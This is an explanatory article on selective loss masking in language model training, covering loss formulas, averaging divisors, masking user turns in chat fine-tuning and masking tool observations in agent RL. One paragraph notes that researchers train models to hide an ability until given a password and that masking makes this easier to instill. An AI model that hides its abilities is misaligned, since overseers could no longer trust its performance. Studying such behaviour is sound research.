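# Selective loss masking: how the choice of training tokens shapes a language model's behavior

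## What a loss mask changes, and what it leaves alone

Selective loss masking is a technique for training language models in which developers choose which tokens the model is trained to predict. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to improve the predictions. A loss mask assigns a one or a zero to each token, and only prediction errors on tokens marked with a one affect the weights.

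Developers use loss masks at every stage of training. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses large amounts of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example conversations or task runs for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts, scored by a reward. The most familiar use of a mask is to avoid training a chat model to produce the user's messages. Developers also mask tool output, tokens that carry little information, wrong steps in a worked solution, bad passages, unverified claims, toxic text, dangerous knowledge and private data. In all of these uses, a masked token normally stays in the text as input to the model, and training still adjusts how the model uses it to predict other tokens.

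### The loss and the mask

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the field, calls this factorization the heart of next-token prediction. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and that sum is the training loss. A loss mask multiplies each term by one or zero:

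L = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and mᵢ is its entry in the mask. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used a loss of this form to train Tülu, an early family of open chat models. They set mᵢ to one for the assistant's tokens and zero for everything else.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the mean is 1.07. If a developer masks the second token, the remaining losses add up to 0.92. The averaged loss is then 0.46 if the software divides by the two unmasked tokens, or 0.31 if it divides by all three.

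By removing the largest of the three errors, the mask also removes the strongest correction. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For a counted token with probability p, training pushes its score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p and pushes the scores of all the alternatives down by the same total. In the example, the values of 1 − p are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Masking the second token removes both the upward push on its score and the downward push on the alternatives. Its probability may still change, because the model uses the same weights at every position and training on the other tokens keeps changing them.

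In code, a mask is usually a single special value. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes the common method in PyTorch, which is to set the target to −100 wherever the loss should not count. PyTorch then skips those positions and averages the loss over the rest. The paper presents a text-to-speech system for Bangla that takes a short recording of a voice as its prompt and speaks new text in that voice. When its developers trained a control version without masking the prompt, the model began its output by repeating the first 1.5 to 2 seconds of the recording, and a measure of voice similarity fell from 0.627 to 0.51. This was one control run, but the failure is what we would expect from the formula, because the recording's tokens counted as targets and the model learned to produce them.

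Mistakes in a mask are easy to make and trigger no error, because the loss simply averages over the wrong tokens. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the mask has to be shifted by one position to match. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some chat templates insert an empty reasoning block into any answer that lacks one, and the model trains on that block unless the developer masks it too. Masking also saves little computation, because the model still has to process every masked token.

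### Two other kinds of masking

An attention mask controls which tokens a language model can read. At each position, the model uses attention to draw on earlier positions, giving each a score for how much it matters. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) shows the standard masking operation, which sets a token's score to minus infinity before the softmax so that its share of attention becomes zero. The model then can't read the token from that position, whether or not it is trained to predict that token.

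*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of mask on the same data. It packs several unrelated documents into one training sequence, with a marker token at the end of each. Packing causes two problems, and each mask fixes one of them. An attention mask stops the model from reading one document while it predicts another, and a loss mask at the markers keeps it from being trained to guess how the next, unrelated document begins.

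"Masking" also refers to an older training method, used for BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks. The developer hides some of the input tokens and trains the model to recover them. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (2026) describes the loss as a sum over the hidden tokens. Diffusion language models still use this idea. The one in *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), for example, computes its loss only where the input has a placeholder. Loss masking is close to the reverse, because it leaves a token visible in the input but doesn't train the model to predict it.

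### What to divide by

The two averages in the example, 0.46 and 0.31, come from the same two errors but train the model differently. Dividing by two gives each counted token a weight of one half, while dividing by three keeps its weight at one third, the same as before masking.

The more tokens are masked, the more it matters whether the loss is divided by the number of kept tokens or by the number of all tokens. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models by RL on only 20% of the tokens in each response, so dividing by the kept tokens made the loss about five times larger. They tried both divisors with two choices of token. Training on tokens whose attention was concentrated on a few earlier positions was stable with either divisor. Training on tokens whose attention was spread widely went badly with both. The model learned little when the loss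 was divided by all tokens, while dividing by the kept tokens caused erratic response lengths and spikes in the gradients, which determine the direction and size of changes to the weights. A developer who had tried only one divisor could have mistaken its effect for a property of the tokens.

AdamW, a widely used optimizer, can weaken the effect of rescaling the loss because it adjusts each step using a running record of past gradients. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) therefore warns that weights in the loss are not ratios of actual updates. A constant factor partly cancels, but one that varies from batch to batch is more likely to matter. Ordinary averaging produces a varying factor because each counted token gets more weight in a batch with fewer of them.

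The divisor also determines how a mask in one example affects the others. For example, two answers might have 100 tokens each, with 80 tokens masked in one of them.

- Divide by all counted tokens in the batch, now 120, and the masked answer's share of the training signal falls from a half to a sixth.
- Average within each answer first, and its share stays at a half, but each of its 20 remaining tokens weighs five times as much as a token in the other answer.
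- Divide by a fixed 200, and every remaining token keeps exactly the weight it had.

Only the fixed divisor leaves the unmasked tokens alone.

The averaging method matters even without a mask, because answers differ in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, compares an answer of 5 tokens and a total loss of 14 with one of 10 tokens and a total loss of 19. Averaging within each answer and then across the two gives 2.35, and each token in the short answer counts twice as much as one in the long answer. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2 and weights every token equally, so long answers dominate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this effect as a hidden preference for length in a common default. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a single stage of SFT left Nvidia's model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. The developers then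 added a second stage that averaged the loss within each conversation, and performance on those tasks recovered. The second stage also used longer training sequences, so the change in averaging may not explain all of the recovery.

Software can get the division wrong by accident. When a batch is too large for the hardware, the program splits it into mini-batches and combines the results. If it averages the loss within each mini-batch and then averages those averages, a mini-batch with 10 counted tokens weighs as much as one with 1,000. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in three widely used training frameworks and traces it to pretraining code. The error is harmless there because every mini-batch has the same number of counted tokens, but prompt masks and answers of varying length make those numbers differ.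 Correcting this error alone raised a model's average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain no larger than the spread between repeated runs, though the training loss became visibly steadier. A separate optimizer bug accounted for most of the damage the paper found. *Tulu 3* (2024) had already described the averaging problem and avoided it by summing the losses instead.

### The target role and the context role

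What a mask leaves in place is easier to state with two terms from Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. A token's target role is its part in training as something the model is trained to predict. Its context role is its part as something the model reads when it predicts later tokens. To keep the two apart, they write the loss with two copies of the text, a target copy y and a context copy c:

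L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, the context c and the targets y are identical copies of the text, so every token except the first and last serves as both context and target. A loss mask removes tokens from y but leaves c unchanged. This matters because the tokens that are better as targets can be worse as context. When Yuan and colleagues corrupted text in one role at a time, the errors that did less harm as targets did more harm as context.

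A model can learn a lot from tokens that serve only as context. In *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025), some training examples are bad responses, each followed by a short verdict that rejects it. The mask is zero on the response and one on the verdict, which trains the model to recognize bad responses without training it to write them.

### How a masked token still shapes the weights

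A masked token still affects what a language model learns because of how the model passes information forward and how training passes corrections back. In the example, where the second of three answer tokens is masked, the process runs as follows.

1. The model reads the first answer token and computes an internal representation there, a list of numbers called a hidden state. From this state it predicts the second token. The mask sets the loss on that prediction to zero, so no correction flows back from it.
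2. The model reads the actual second token from the training text, whatever it would have guessed itself, and computes a hidden state for it.
3. From the second token's hidden state the model predicts the third token. This prediction counts. Its gradient flows back through the second token's state and into the weights that produced it.
4. If the answer went on, later positions would attend to the second token as well. Each of their counted losses would send a further gradient back along that path.

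Write ℓₖ for the loss on token k, and hᵢ for the hidden state that the model computes when it reads token i. The gradient that arrives at hᵢ is then

Σ mₖ ∂ℓₖ/∂hᵢ, summed over all k greater than i.

The token's own mask entry, mᵢ, does not appear in this sum. Setting it to zero stops the states before token i from being trained to predict it, but doesn't change the corrections that reach token i's own state, which depend on which later tokens count. A masked stretch in the middle of a text therefore still affects training through the counted tokens after it, while one at the very end, with no counted token after it, affects only the divisor.

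Monea and colleagues also split the gradient into a part that trains each position to predict the next token and a part that trains it to store information for later positions. They suspected that these two purposes conflict because one hidden state has to serve both, so they built a model that separates them by adding an extra step for prediction. Its validation loss was lower than a standard model's by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. A control with the same extra step but no separation achieved half or more of that gain, so the conflict explains only part of it, about 0.02 at every size. A follow-up, *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026), reports a gain of 0.02 to 0.03 in a billion-parameter model with almost no overhead when the model runs. Inside a long masked stretch, the prediction part of the gradient is zero, so the hidden states there are trained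 only to store information that helps predict later unmasked text.

It is less clear how much that memory training matters. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) cut the gradients from later losses to earlier positions and measured how much the model's performance dropped. On an artificial task that required early positions to prepare for later ones, the error rose from below 0.1 to about 1 or more, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, the performance of a small GPT-2 model dropped only slightly. The features that helped with the next token mostly helped with later tokens too. However, the drop grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. The experiment still trained every position on its own prediction. Masked positions don't get that training, so cutting the later gradients there could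 reduce performance more.

Methods for choosing which tokens to mask have begun to account for the second path. In *AlphaToken*, Liu, Wu and Du (2026) score each token both as a label and as context, and mask the low scorers. On one 4-billion-parameter model, the combined score led to an overall result of 56.2, against 54.7 for a score based only on the token's own loss and 52.9 for one based only on its influence on later tokens. This success is odd because the mask switches off only the token's own loss, so the influence on later tokens that the score measures stays in training whether or not the token is masked.

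Masked tokens still serve as context, which can also make training too easy. Singh and colleagues taught models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, using a larger model's written reasoning followed by its verdict. In one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, where only the mask differed, ranking quality fell from 31.5 when the loss counted both the reasoning and the verdict to 30.3 when it counted only the verdict. A likely problem is that the reasoning often states the verdict first, so the model can copy the answer instead of working it out. The score rose to 34.2 when the researchers moved the first half of the reasoning into the prompt and removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. The second half stayed in place unfiltered, so the model could often still copy the answer, and the comparison doesn't isolate which change helped. It does show that two models trained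 with the same tokens counted can perform quite differently depending on the context they read.

### Six things to do with a token

Masking is one of several treatments a developer can give to a token, and they differ in which role they touch.

| Option | What the developer does | Target role | Context role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Counts the loss in full | Model learns to produce the token | Model learns to use the token |
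| Down-weight | Multiplies the loss by a number between 0 and 1 | Weakened | Unchanged |
| Mask | Multiplies the loss by 0 | Switched off | Unchanged |
| Penalize | Uses a loss that pushes the token's probability down | Reversed | Unchanged |
| Mark | Adds a label to the input that says what kind of token this is | Kept | Changed: later predictions read the token with its label |
| Remove | Puts a placeholder where the token was | Switched off | Switched off: only the placeholder is readable |

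Down-weighting avoids an all-or-nothing choice, and Li and colleagues turned to it after their hard masks proved either limiting or unstable. Penalizing, usually done with the unlikelihood loss, is the only option in the table that trains the model directly against a token, though people often mistake masking for penalizing.

The effect of marking tokens depends on where the label goes. Yuan and colleagues attach a label to the representation of each token. Since the model predicts a token before reading it, the label can affect only the predictions that come afterward. A label placed before a whole span (a run of neighboring tokens, such as a phrase or sentence) also affects the predictions inside the span, and so affects the tokens' role as targets too. An attention mask could do the opposite of a loss mask by keeping a token as a target while hiding it from every later position.

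Assessing any use of masking therefore means asking what the model learns to produce, what it learns only to read, and what it is never corrected on. The uncorrected tokens are the easiest to overlook because the mask exists only during training. When the finished model generates text, it has to choose a token at every position, including the kinds of position that were masked. How much this matters depends on whether the model will have to write such tokens itself. For example, a chat model rarely needs to write its user's next question, but a model that solves problems has to write every step of the solution.

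## Masking the user's words in chat training

A chat model has to write replies, not user messages, so developers usually count the loss only on the assistant's turns during supervised fine-tuning. The mask is zero on the user's messages, the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and most of the markers that separate turns.

### One conversation, token by token

Gottesman (2024), in *Mask Your User Tokens*, prints the labels for a short conversation. The user supplies a text, the assistant says it has read it, the user asks what describes software in the text, and the assistant answers with a one-item list. A chat template, a fixed format for turning messages into one string, adds a header before each message to show whose turn it is and an end marker after it.

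| Token group | In the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's text, with its header and end marker | No | The user and the application supply it |
| Header of the assistant's first turn | No | The application inserts it to request a reply |
| First reply | Yes, 7 tokens | The model has to write it |
| End marker of the first reply | Yes, 1 token | The model has to stop by itself |
| The user's question, with its header and end marker | No | The user and the application supply it |
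| Header of the assistant's second turn | No | The application inserts it |
| Second reply | Yes, 3 tokens | The model has to write it |
| End marker of the second reply | Yes, 1 token | The model has to stop by itself |
| End-of-text token after the conversation | No | The reply is already over |

Only 12 tokens count. To see what they train, write u₁ and u₂ for the user's messages and a₁ and a₂ for the replies. Leaving the template tokens aside, training without a mask would raise the sum

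log p(u₁) + log p(a₁ | u₁) + log p(u₂ | u₁, a₁) + log p(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂)

The mask drops the first and third terms. The other two are the probabilities of each reply given the conversation so far, the only probabilities used when the model answers. The dropped terms can make up most of the unmasked loss. In a guide to prompt masking, Raschka gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token reply, where about 95% of the unmasked loss would come from the prompt.

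Reversing the mask produces a model of the user instead, from conversations that could equally be used to train an assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does this to build artificial users for testing and training assistants. It computes the loss on the user's messages and their end markers in real conversations, and adds a special token that the simulated user outputs to leave the conversation.

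When a conversation has several replies, developers must also choose which ones to include in the loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a language model, one that answers directly and one that reasons in writing first. The developers computed the loss on every assistant turn for the first version, but only on the last turn and its reasoning for the second. For the second version, they also split each conversation into up to five examples ending at successive replies. The report doesn't explain the difference, but a possible reason is that some chat templates delete reasoning from earlier turns. The template of the Qwen3 models keeps it only in the last turn, according to *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's 2025 account of how it trained its small model SmolLM3. With such a template, computing the loss on earlier turns would train the model to answer without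 reasoning.

Training on the replies also shifts the probabilities of the user's words, since both depend on the same weights. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning with the ordinary mask. Fine-tuning lowered the probabilities of the prompts, while the probabilities of the replies mostly stayed about the same.

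### What goes wrong without the mask

A model that trains on whole transcripts also learns to write user messages, and it may write them at the wrong moment. In 2021, a developer trained a customer-service model this way. During a demonstration to a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment, which the developer eventually traced to a message from a user. The story is second-hand and nobody trained a masked version for comparison, but the failure is consistent with training on user messages. A model trained this way could also leak private details from those messages.

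Alignment researchers often fine-tune a model to have some unusual behavior and then study it, and they commonly leave out the mask. Some researchers who train models to hide an ability until given a password have found that masking everything but the replies makes the behavior easier to instill without damaging the model's other abilities. They suspect two causes. These projects often use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and predicting prompts may use up that limited capacity. Many transcripts also share the same long system prompt, so without a mask the model trains on that text repeatedly.

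The mistake may not do much harm in commercial products. Language models often get better at one task by training on related ones, and pretraining depends on this. Even strong advocates of the mask expect trouble mainly in research, where an unintended training target can confound an experiment on how a model generalizes. Hugging Face found that masking the user's turns usually improved benchmark scores by only a few points. The largest gain for SmolLM3 was on IFEval, which tests whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The developers think this is because the model trained with the mask was less likely to restate the prompt.

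Software defaults help explain why people leave the mask off. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, describes two data formats with opposite defaults. If the developer supplies pairs of prompts and completions, the tool masks the prompts. If the developer supplies the same exchange as a list of messages, the tool trains on every token unless the developer turns on a separate setting. That setting needs a template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. A forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, reports that the tool rejected the setting for models that can process images, even when all the training data was text.

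Even a correct mask may leave some of the user's language in the training loss. Replies often quote the user, sometimes whole paragraphs at a time, and those words are included in the loss because they appear in the assistant's turn. The model may learn only to copy a passage it can see, rather than to invent a user's message, but no experiment here distinguishes between the two.

### When training on the prompt helps

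The strongest reason to include the prompt in the loss is that short replies contain few tokens to learn from. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) tested this by giving prompt tokens a weight between 0 (the ordinary mask) and 1 (no mask). OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered such a setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets with ten weights, and tested each trained model on 13 benchmarks.

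In two of the datasets, replies were several times as long as prompts, and the weight on prompt tokens made no significant difference. For the third, the researchers reversed long exchanges so that the model had to predict the instruction from the answer. Prompts in this dataset averaged 179 tokens and replies 15. The weight did matter here, and a fitted curve put the best value at about 0.24. Because the prompts were so much longer than the replies, that value still gave them about three quarters of the total weight. The best value also depended on the test. On four benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers, weights between 0.01 and 0.1 were best, with gains of under two percentage points. On two benchmarks that called for long answers, scores kept rising as the weight approached 1, with a gain of about 20 points.

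OpenAI had explained its setting as a way to stabilize training on short replies. In Huerta-Enochian and Ko's experiment, however, small prompt weights made the training loss more erratic while benchmark scores improved, which suggests that the benefit came from something else. The researchers suggest that small weights kept the model closer to its pretrained state, while larger ones reduced memorization. With weights up to about 0.1, the model reproduced most of its training answers nearly word for word, and above that the overlap fell. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between neighboring weights mean little.

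Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, reached a similar explanation using a different method. They gave prompts and replies equal weight in the loss but left out the template tokens. The benefit was largest when prompts were long and replies short, or when there were few examples. On one set of about 13,500 examples with long prompts and short replies, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. The paper's claim of gains above 100% is based on results like this, but a model that wins fewer than one comparison in ten is still a poor assistant. With LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples with longer replies, the win rate stayed at 33%.

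In the LIMA runs, training with prompt loss clearly reduced memorization. Measured on the replies alone, the loss was higher on the training examples (1.45, against 1.37 without it) and lower on new examples (1.17 against 1.32), meaning the model fitted its training replies less closely and predicted unfamiliar replies better. A more familiar remedy, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, preserved scores on traditional language tasks but nearly erased the model's ability to follow instructions.

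Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight on replies as well. They tried 35 combinations of weights on every pairing of five models and three datasets, for 525 training runs. The ordinary mask was never the best of the 35, and picking the best combination for each model and dataset raised the average benchmark score by 6.55% relative to it.

Both findings are weaker than they look. The researchers chose each winner by the same scores they reported, so luck inflates the gain. If all 35 combinations were equally good, the ordinary mask would still have about a 65% chance of never winning in 15 contests. In one contest, the winner gave the prompt no weight, so it differed from the ordinary mask only by a constant factor on the loss. It still scored a full point higher, which gives some idea of how much scores can vary when the same tokens count.

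A better estimate comes from a second round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The combinations that had won before this round still led by 2.44% after it. Some individual gains also look too large to be luck. For example, Mistral 7B rose from 53.2 to 64.0 on one dataset with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a reply weight of 0.4. Prompt loss probably helps in some settings, but the paper gives no reliable way to predict which.

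Its evidence on length also conflicts with the two earlier papers. Chatterjee and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.5 between prompt weight and the length of replies relative to prompts. But they calculated this from only three datasets, and 0.5 is the lowest positive rank correlation possible with three points. The earlier results rest on datasets that differ much more in length, and on direct signs of memorization.

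The disagreement over IFEval is harder to explain. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight for IFEval averaged 0.48, the highest of their five benchmarks, whereas Hugging Face found that masking improved IFEval scores the most. Reply length may partly explain this. In SmolLM3's early training mix, replies averaged about 2,150 tokens and the context only 266, so the model had plenty of reply text to learn from.

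Prompt loss could also help in languages that a model knows poorly, because the prompts give it extra practice in the language. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 school mathematics problems in nine languages. Average accuracy was 39.4% without masking the prompts and 38.7% with masking. The gap was wider when English and French were excluded, at 31.8% without masking and 29.7% with it.

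The results for single languages are less consistent. The unmasked model scored higher in Yoruba (25.6% against 19.6%), Swahili and Zulu, and the masked model in Igbo, Hausa, English and French. Each language had only 250 test questions, and the comparison used one training run per setting. Ogundepo and colleagues kept the prompts in the loss for their later experiments. That was a reasonable choice for their data, but the results are weak evidence for a general rule.

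These experiments suggest that a prompt weight above zero is worth trying when replies are much shorter than prompts or when examples are few. The choice of weight seems to matter little when replies are long and examples are plentiful, which is usually true of training data with written-out reasoning.

### How much the replies teach on their own

Response tuning removes the user's instructions from the training data entirely, so they serve as neither context nor targets. The developer trains the model on the replies alone, without any examples of which reply belongs to which request.

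Models trained only on replies, without the prompts, follow instructions surprisingly well. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on the replies from the LIMA dataset. It won 43.3% of comparisons with a model trained on both prompts and replies, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won 2.4%. Some replies begin by rephrasing the request, which could have taught the model how replies relate to prompts, but removing such openings made almost no difference in a test on a second model, OLMo.

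Pretraining had apparently already taught the model which replies suit which instructions. Given an instruction, the untuned Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the correct reply than to a reply to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did. But it assigned even higher probabilities to other kinds of continuation, such as a further list of instructions. Training on replies made replies in general more likely, and the model then used what it already knew to produce a suitable one.

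The training replies don't have to be typical of chat either. A model trained only to write poems from their titles won about 23% of comparisons on general requests, although training on chess games didn't help. Hewitt and colleagues also left Llama 2's weights unchanged and adjusted its output with three hand-written rules, which gradually raised the chance of ending the reply, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4% of comparisons. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instruction examples, which would make these results less surprising. However, response tuning gave similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such examples.

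An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that models met more of a request's separate requirements after training on prompt-reply pairs than after response tuning. The share met was 0.77 against 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.79 against 0.74 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one example, the request required keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons, but the response-tuned model put them before the question and used commas.

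Response tuning can also teach models to refuse. When An and colleagues mixed refusals into the training replies but left out the dangerous requests that had prompted them, the models learned to refuse dangerous requests almost as often as models trained on prompt-reply pairs. Seeing prompts in training therefore seems to matter most for precision, while much of the general ability to answer was already present. Training on prompts alone can also bring out some of this ability. In experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, models trained only on the prompts of a large, varied dataset improved on four of five benchmarks.

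Deleting context can still do damage that benchmarks don't detect. A software bug once removed the system messages, including instructions to play a character, from Hugging Face's training data. The replies were still in character, but the instructions that explained them were missing. The model learned to ignore the system message and sometimes changed character mid-conversation. Its benchmark scores looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them. The developers noticed the problem only when they asked the model to talk like a pirate. Masking the loss on the system messages would not have caused this problem, because the messages would have stayed in the model's input.

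### Tokens that open and close a turn

In an ordinary chat, the end marker is the only template token that the model itself must write. If the mask covers it by mistake, the model trains on every word of a reply but gets no training in when to stop. People who fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct by following common guides ran into this error.

1. The examples in a batch differ in length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with a padding token.
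2. The developer reuses the model's end token as the padding token.
3. The software masks every token that matches the padding token. This covers the filler, as intended, but also the real end of each reply.
4. The finished model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

Using a separate padding token prevents the error. A model that keeps generating past the end of its answer was not necessarily trained with a bad mask, because other mistakes cause the same behavior. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, the GitHub user vwxyzjn traced one case to data preparation, where the software hadn't added an end token to the examples, so there was no end token to mask or learn.

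The model may also have learned to produce the right end token while the software that runs it stops only at a different one. Hugging Face warns that some Qwen base models need their end token changed to match the chat template. Forgather's guide *eos and generate stopping* explains that one setting in the generation configuration decides where output stops, whatever end token the tokenizer lists. If the raw output is printed with special tokens visible, text that continues past the end token means the stopping rule is wrong, while an end token that never appears points to a fault in the training.

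Including too many template tokens in the loss is usually less serious. The forum thread *How do LLMs identify generation start point during fine-tuning?* describes how a model trained on all tokens learns to predict the headers along with the messages. Training on the assistant's header does little harm, because the header is always the same and the application inserts it anyway. The sample template in *The Smol Training Playbook* includes it in the loss. Training on the user's header is riskier, because it teaches the model to open a user's turn after finishing its own. If the software then fails to stop at the end marker, the model is likely to write the user's next message.

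### Checking a chat mask

The quickest way to check the mask is to print one batch before training, as Raschka recommends, with each token beside its label and whether it counts toward the loss. The first word of each reply, the last word and the end marker should count, and system messages, user messages and padding should not. Tool output in agent runs is normally excluded too, because the model doesn't write it. If the first word of a reply is excluded, the cause is often that the developer shifted the labels by one position and the software then shifted them again. Comparing the training losses of masked and unmasked runs is much less useful, because the two averages cover different tokens.

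A developer can check whether the user's words were masked by giving the trained model the header of a user's turn and letting it write. Fluent messages in the style of the training users suggest that the mask was missing. One researcher discovered an unmasked run by accident, when an interpretability tool (software for examining a model's internal activity) showed that the model was making oddly strong predictions about what the user would do before the user had written anything.

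Chatterjee and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the probabilities their models assigned to prompts. This suggests a more exact test: compare the loss on unseen user messages before and after fine-tuning. Their models became worse at predicting prompts when trained with the ordinary mask, so a large improvement would be a warning sign. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because training on replies that share the users' subject or quote their words could also make user messages easier to predict.

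## Masking what the environment says in agent training

An agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a computer's command line. The text of an agent's run alternates between actions and observations. An action is what the model writes, usually some reasoning followed by a command. An observation is what comes back, such as search results, a web page or terminal output. A run therefore has the form

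x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …

where x is the task, each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows it. Developers usually treat observations as they treat a user's messages in chat training. The mask is one on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and zero on everything else.

### The case for the mask

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) warns that a model trained on tool output learns to write what it expects a tool to return instead of calling the tool and reading the result. A web agent might make up a price or a confirmation page. The training loss would keep falling, so the developer would see no sign of trouble. Verma presents this as a practical rule and does not compare masked and unmasked models.

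The mask is also easy to get wrong, because observations can make up 90% of an agent's training text. The chat template for the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that Hugging Face's assistant-only setting needs. According to Verma, some versions of the tool stop with an error, while others produce a mask of all zeros and train on nothing. A one-line check that the mask contains some ones catches the all-zero case.

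### Why the rule is stricter in RL

In supervised fine-tuning, unmasking an observation adds an ordinary prediction loss, which trains the model to predict what the tool actually returned. The target is always correct, though learning to predict it may not be useful.

In RL, the software gives each of the model's own runs an advantage, a number that is positive if the run went better than expected and negative if it went worse. The policy-gradient loss uses this number to raise the probability of tokens in good runs and lower the probability of tokens in bad ones. To see which tokens belong in that loss, write hₜ for everything that comes before action aₜ. The probability of a run is then a product over its turns:

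P(run) = ∏ p(aₜ | hₜ) · P_env(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The model's weights affect only the first factor. The second describes how the environment responds, and training can't change how a search engine works. When we take the gradient of the expected reward, the environment's factor drops out, leaving

∇J = E[ Σ Âₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | hₜ) ]

where Âₜ is the advantage. The mask on observations follows directly from this formula. Without the mask, training would add a term for text that the model didn't choose.

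That term can teach the model falsehoods. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions with a search engine. One question is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born, and the search engine returns a page stating that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. If the agent misreads the page and gives the wrong town, the run gets a negative advantage, and an unmasked loss would lower the probability of the true sentence about her birthplace.

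Jin and colleagues found that masking the retrieved text raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 34.3% to 43.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2% to 30.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real search engine with a simulated one during training, reports a smaller gain for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 34.5% to 36.1%. Training was also unstable without the mask. Both experiments applied the policy-gradient loss to the retrieved text, so they are strong evidence against doing that but provide little evidence about using an ordinary prediction loss on the same tokens.

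### Unmasking observations before RL

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the prediction loss in supervised fine-tuning. They used 50,000 terminal runs generated by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 45% of the tokens in observations. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in two versions. One trained on actions only. The other, which they call ActObs, also trained on observations, with a weight λ:

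L = −(Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(observation tokens)) / (|A| + λ|O|)

Here |A| and |O| are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual mask, and ActObs sets it to 1. If the other 55% of tokens are all actions, the observations' share of the total weight is

0.45λ / (0.55 + 0.45λ)

This share is 45% when λ is 1 and about 7.6% when λ is 0.1. The true shares are slightly higher because the task prompts, which remain masked, take up some of the other 55%. The divisor also grows with λ, so an action token has 55% of its usual weight when λ is 1 and 92% when λ is 0.1.

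Zhang and colleagues then trained both versions with the same RL method, GRPO, masking observations as usual. GRPO samples several attempts at each task and compares each attempt with the average of its group. They tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16, the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

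| Model and measure | Before RL, actions only | Before RL, ActObs | After RL, actions only | After RL, ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pass@1 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4B, pass@16 | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B, pass@1 | 9.2% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8B, pass@16 | 24.7% | 22.5% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Before RL, unmasking made little difference to the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one. After RL, the smaller ActObs model was better on both measures. The larger one did worse with a single attempt per task but solved more tasks when given 16, so a developer using the larger model with one attempt per task would have done better with the usual mask.

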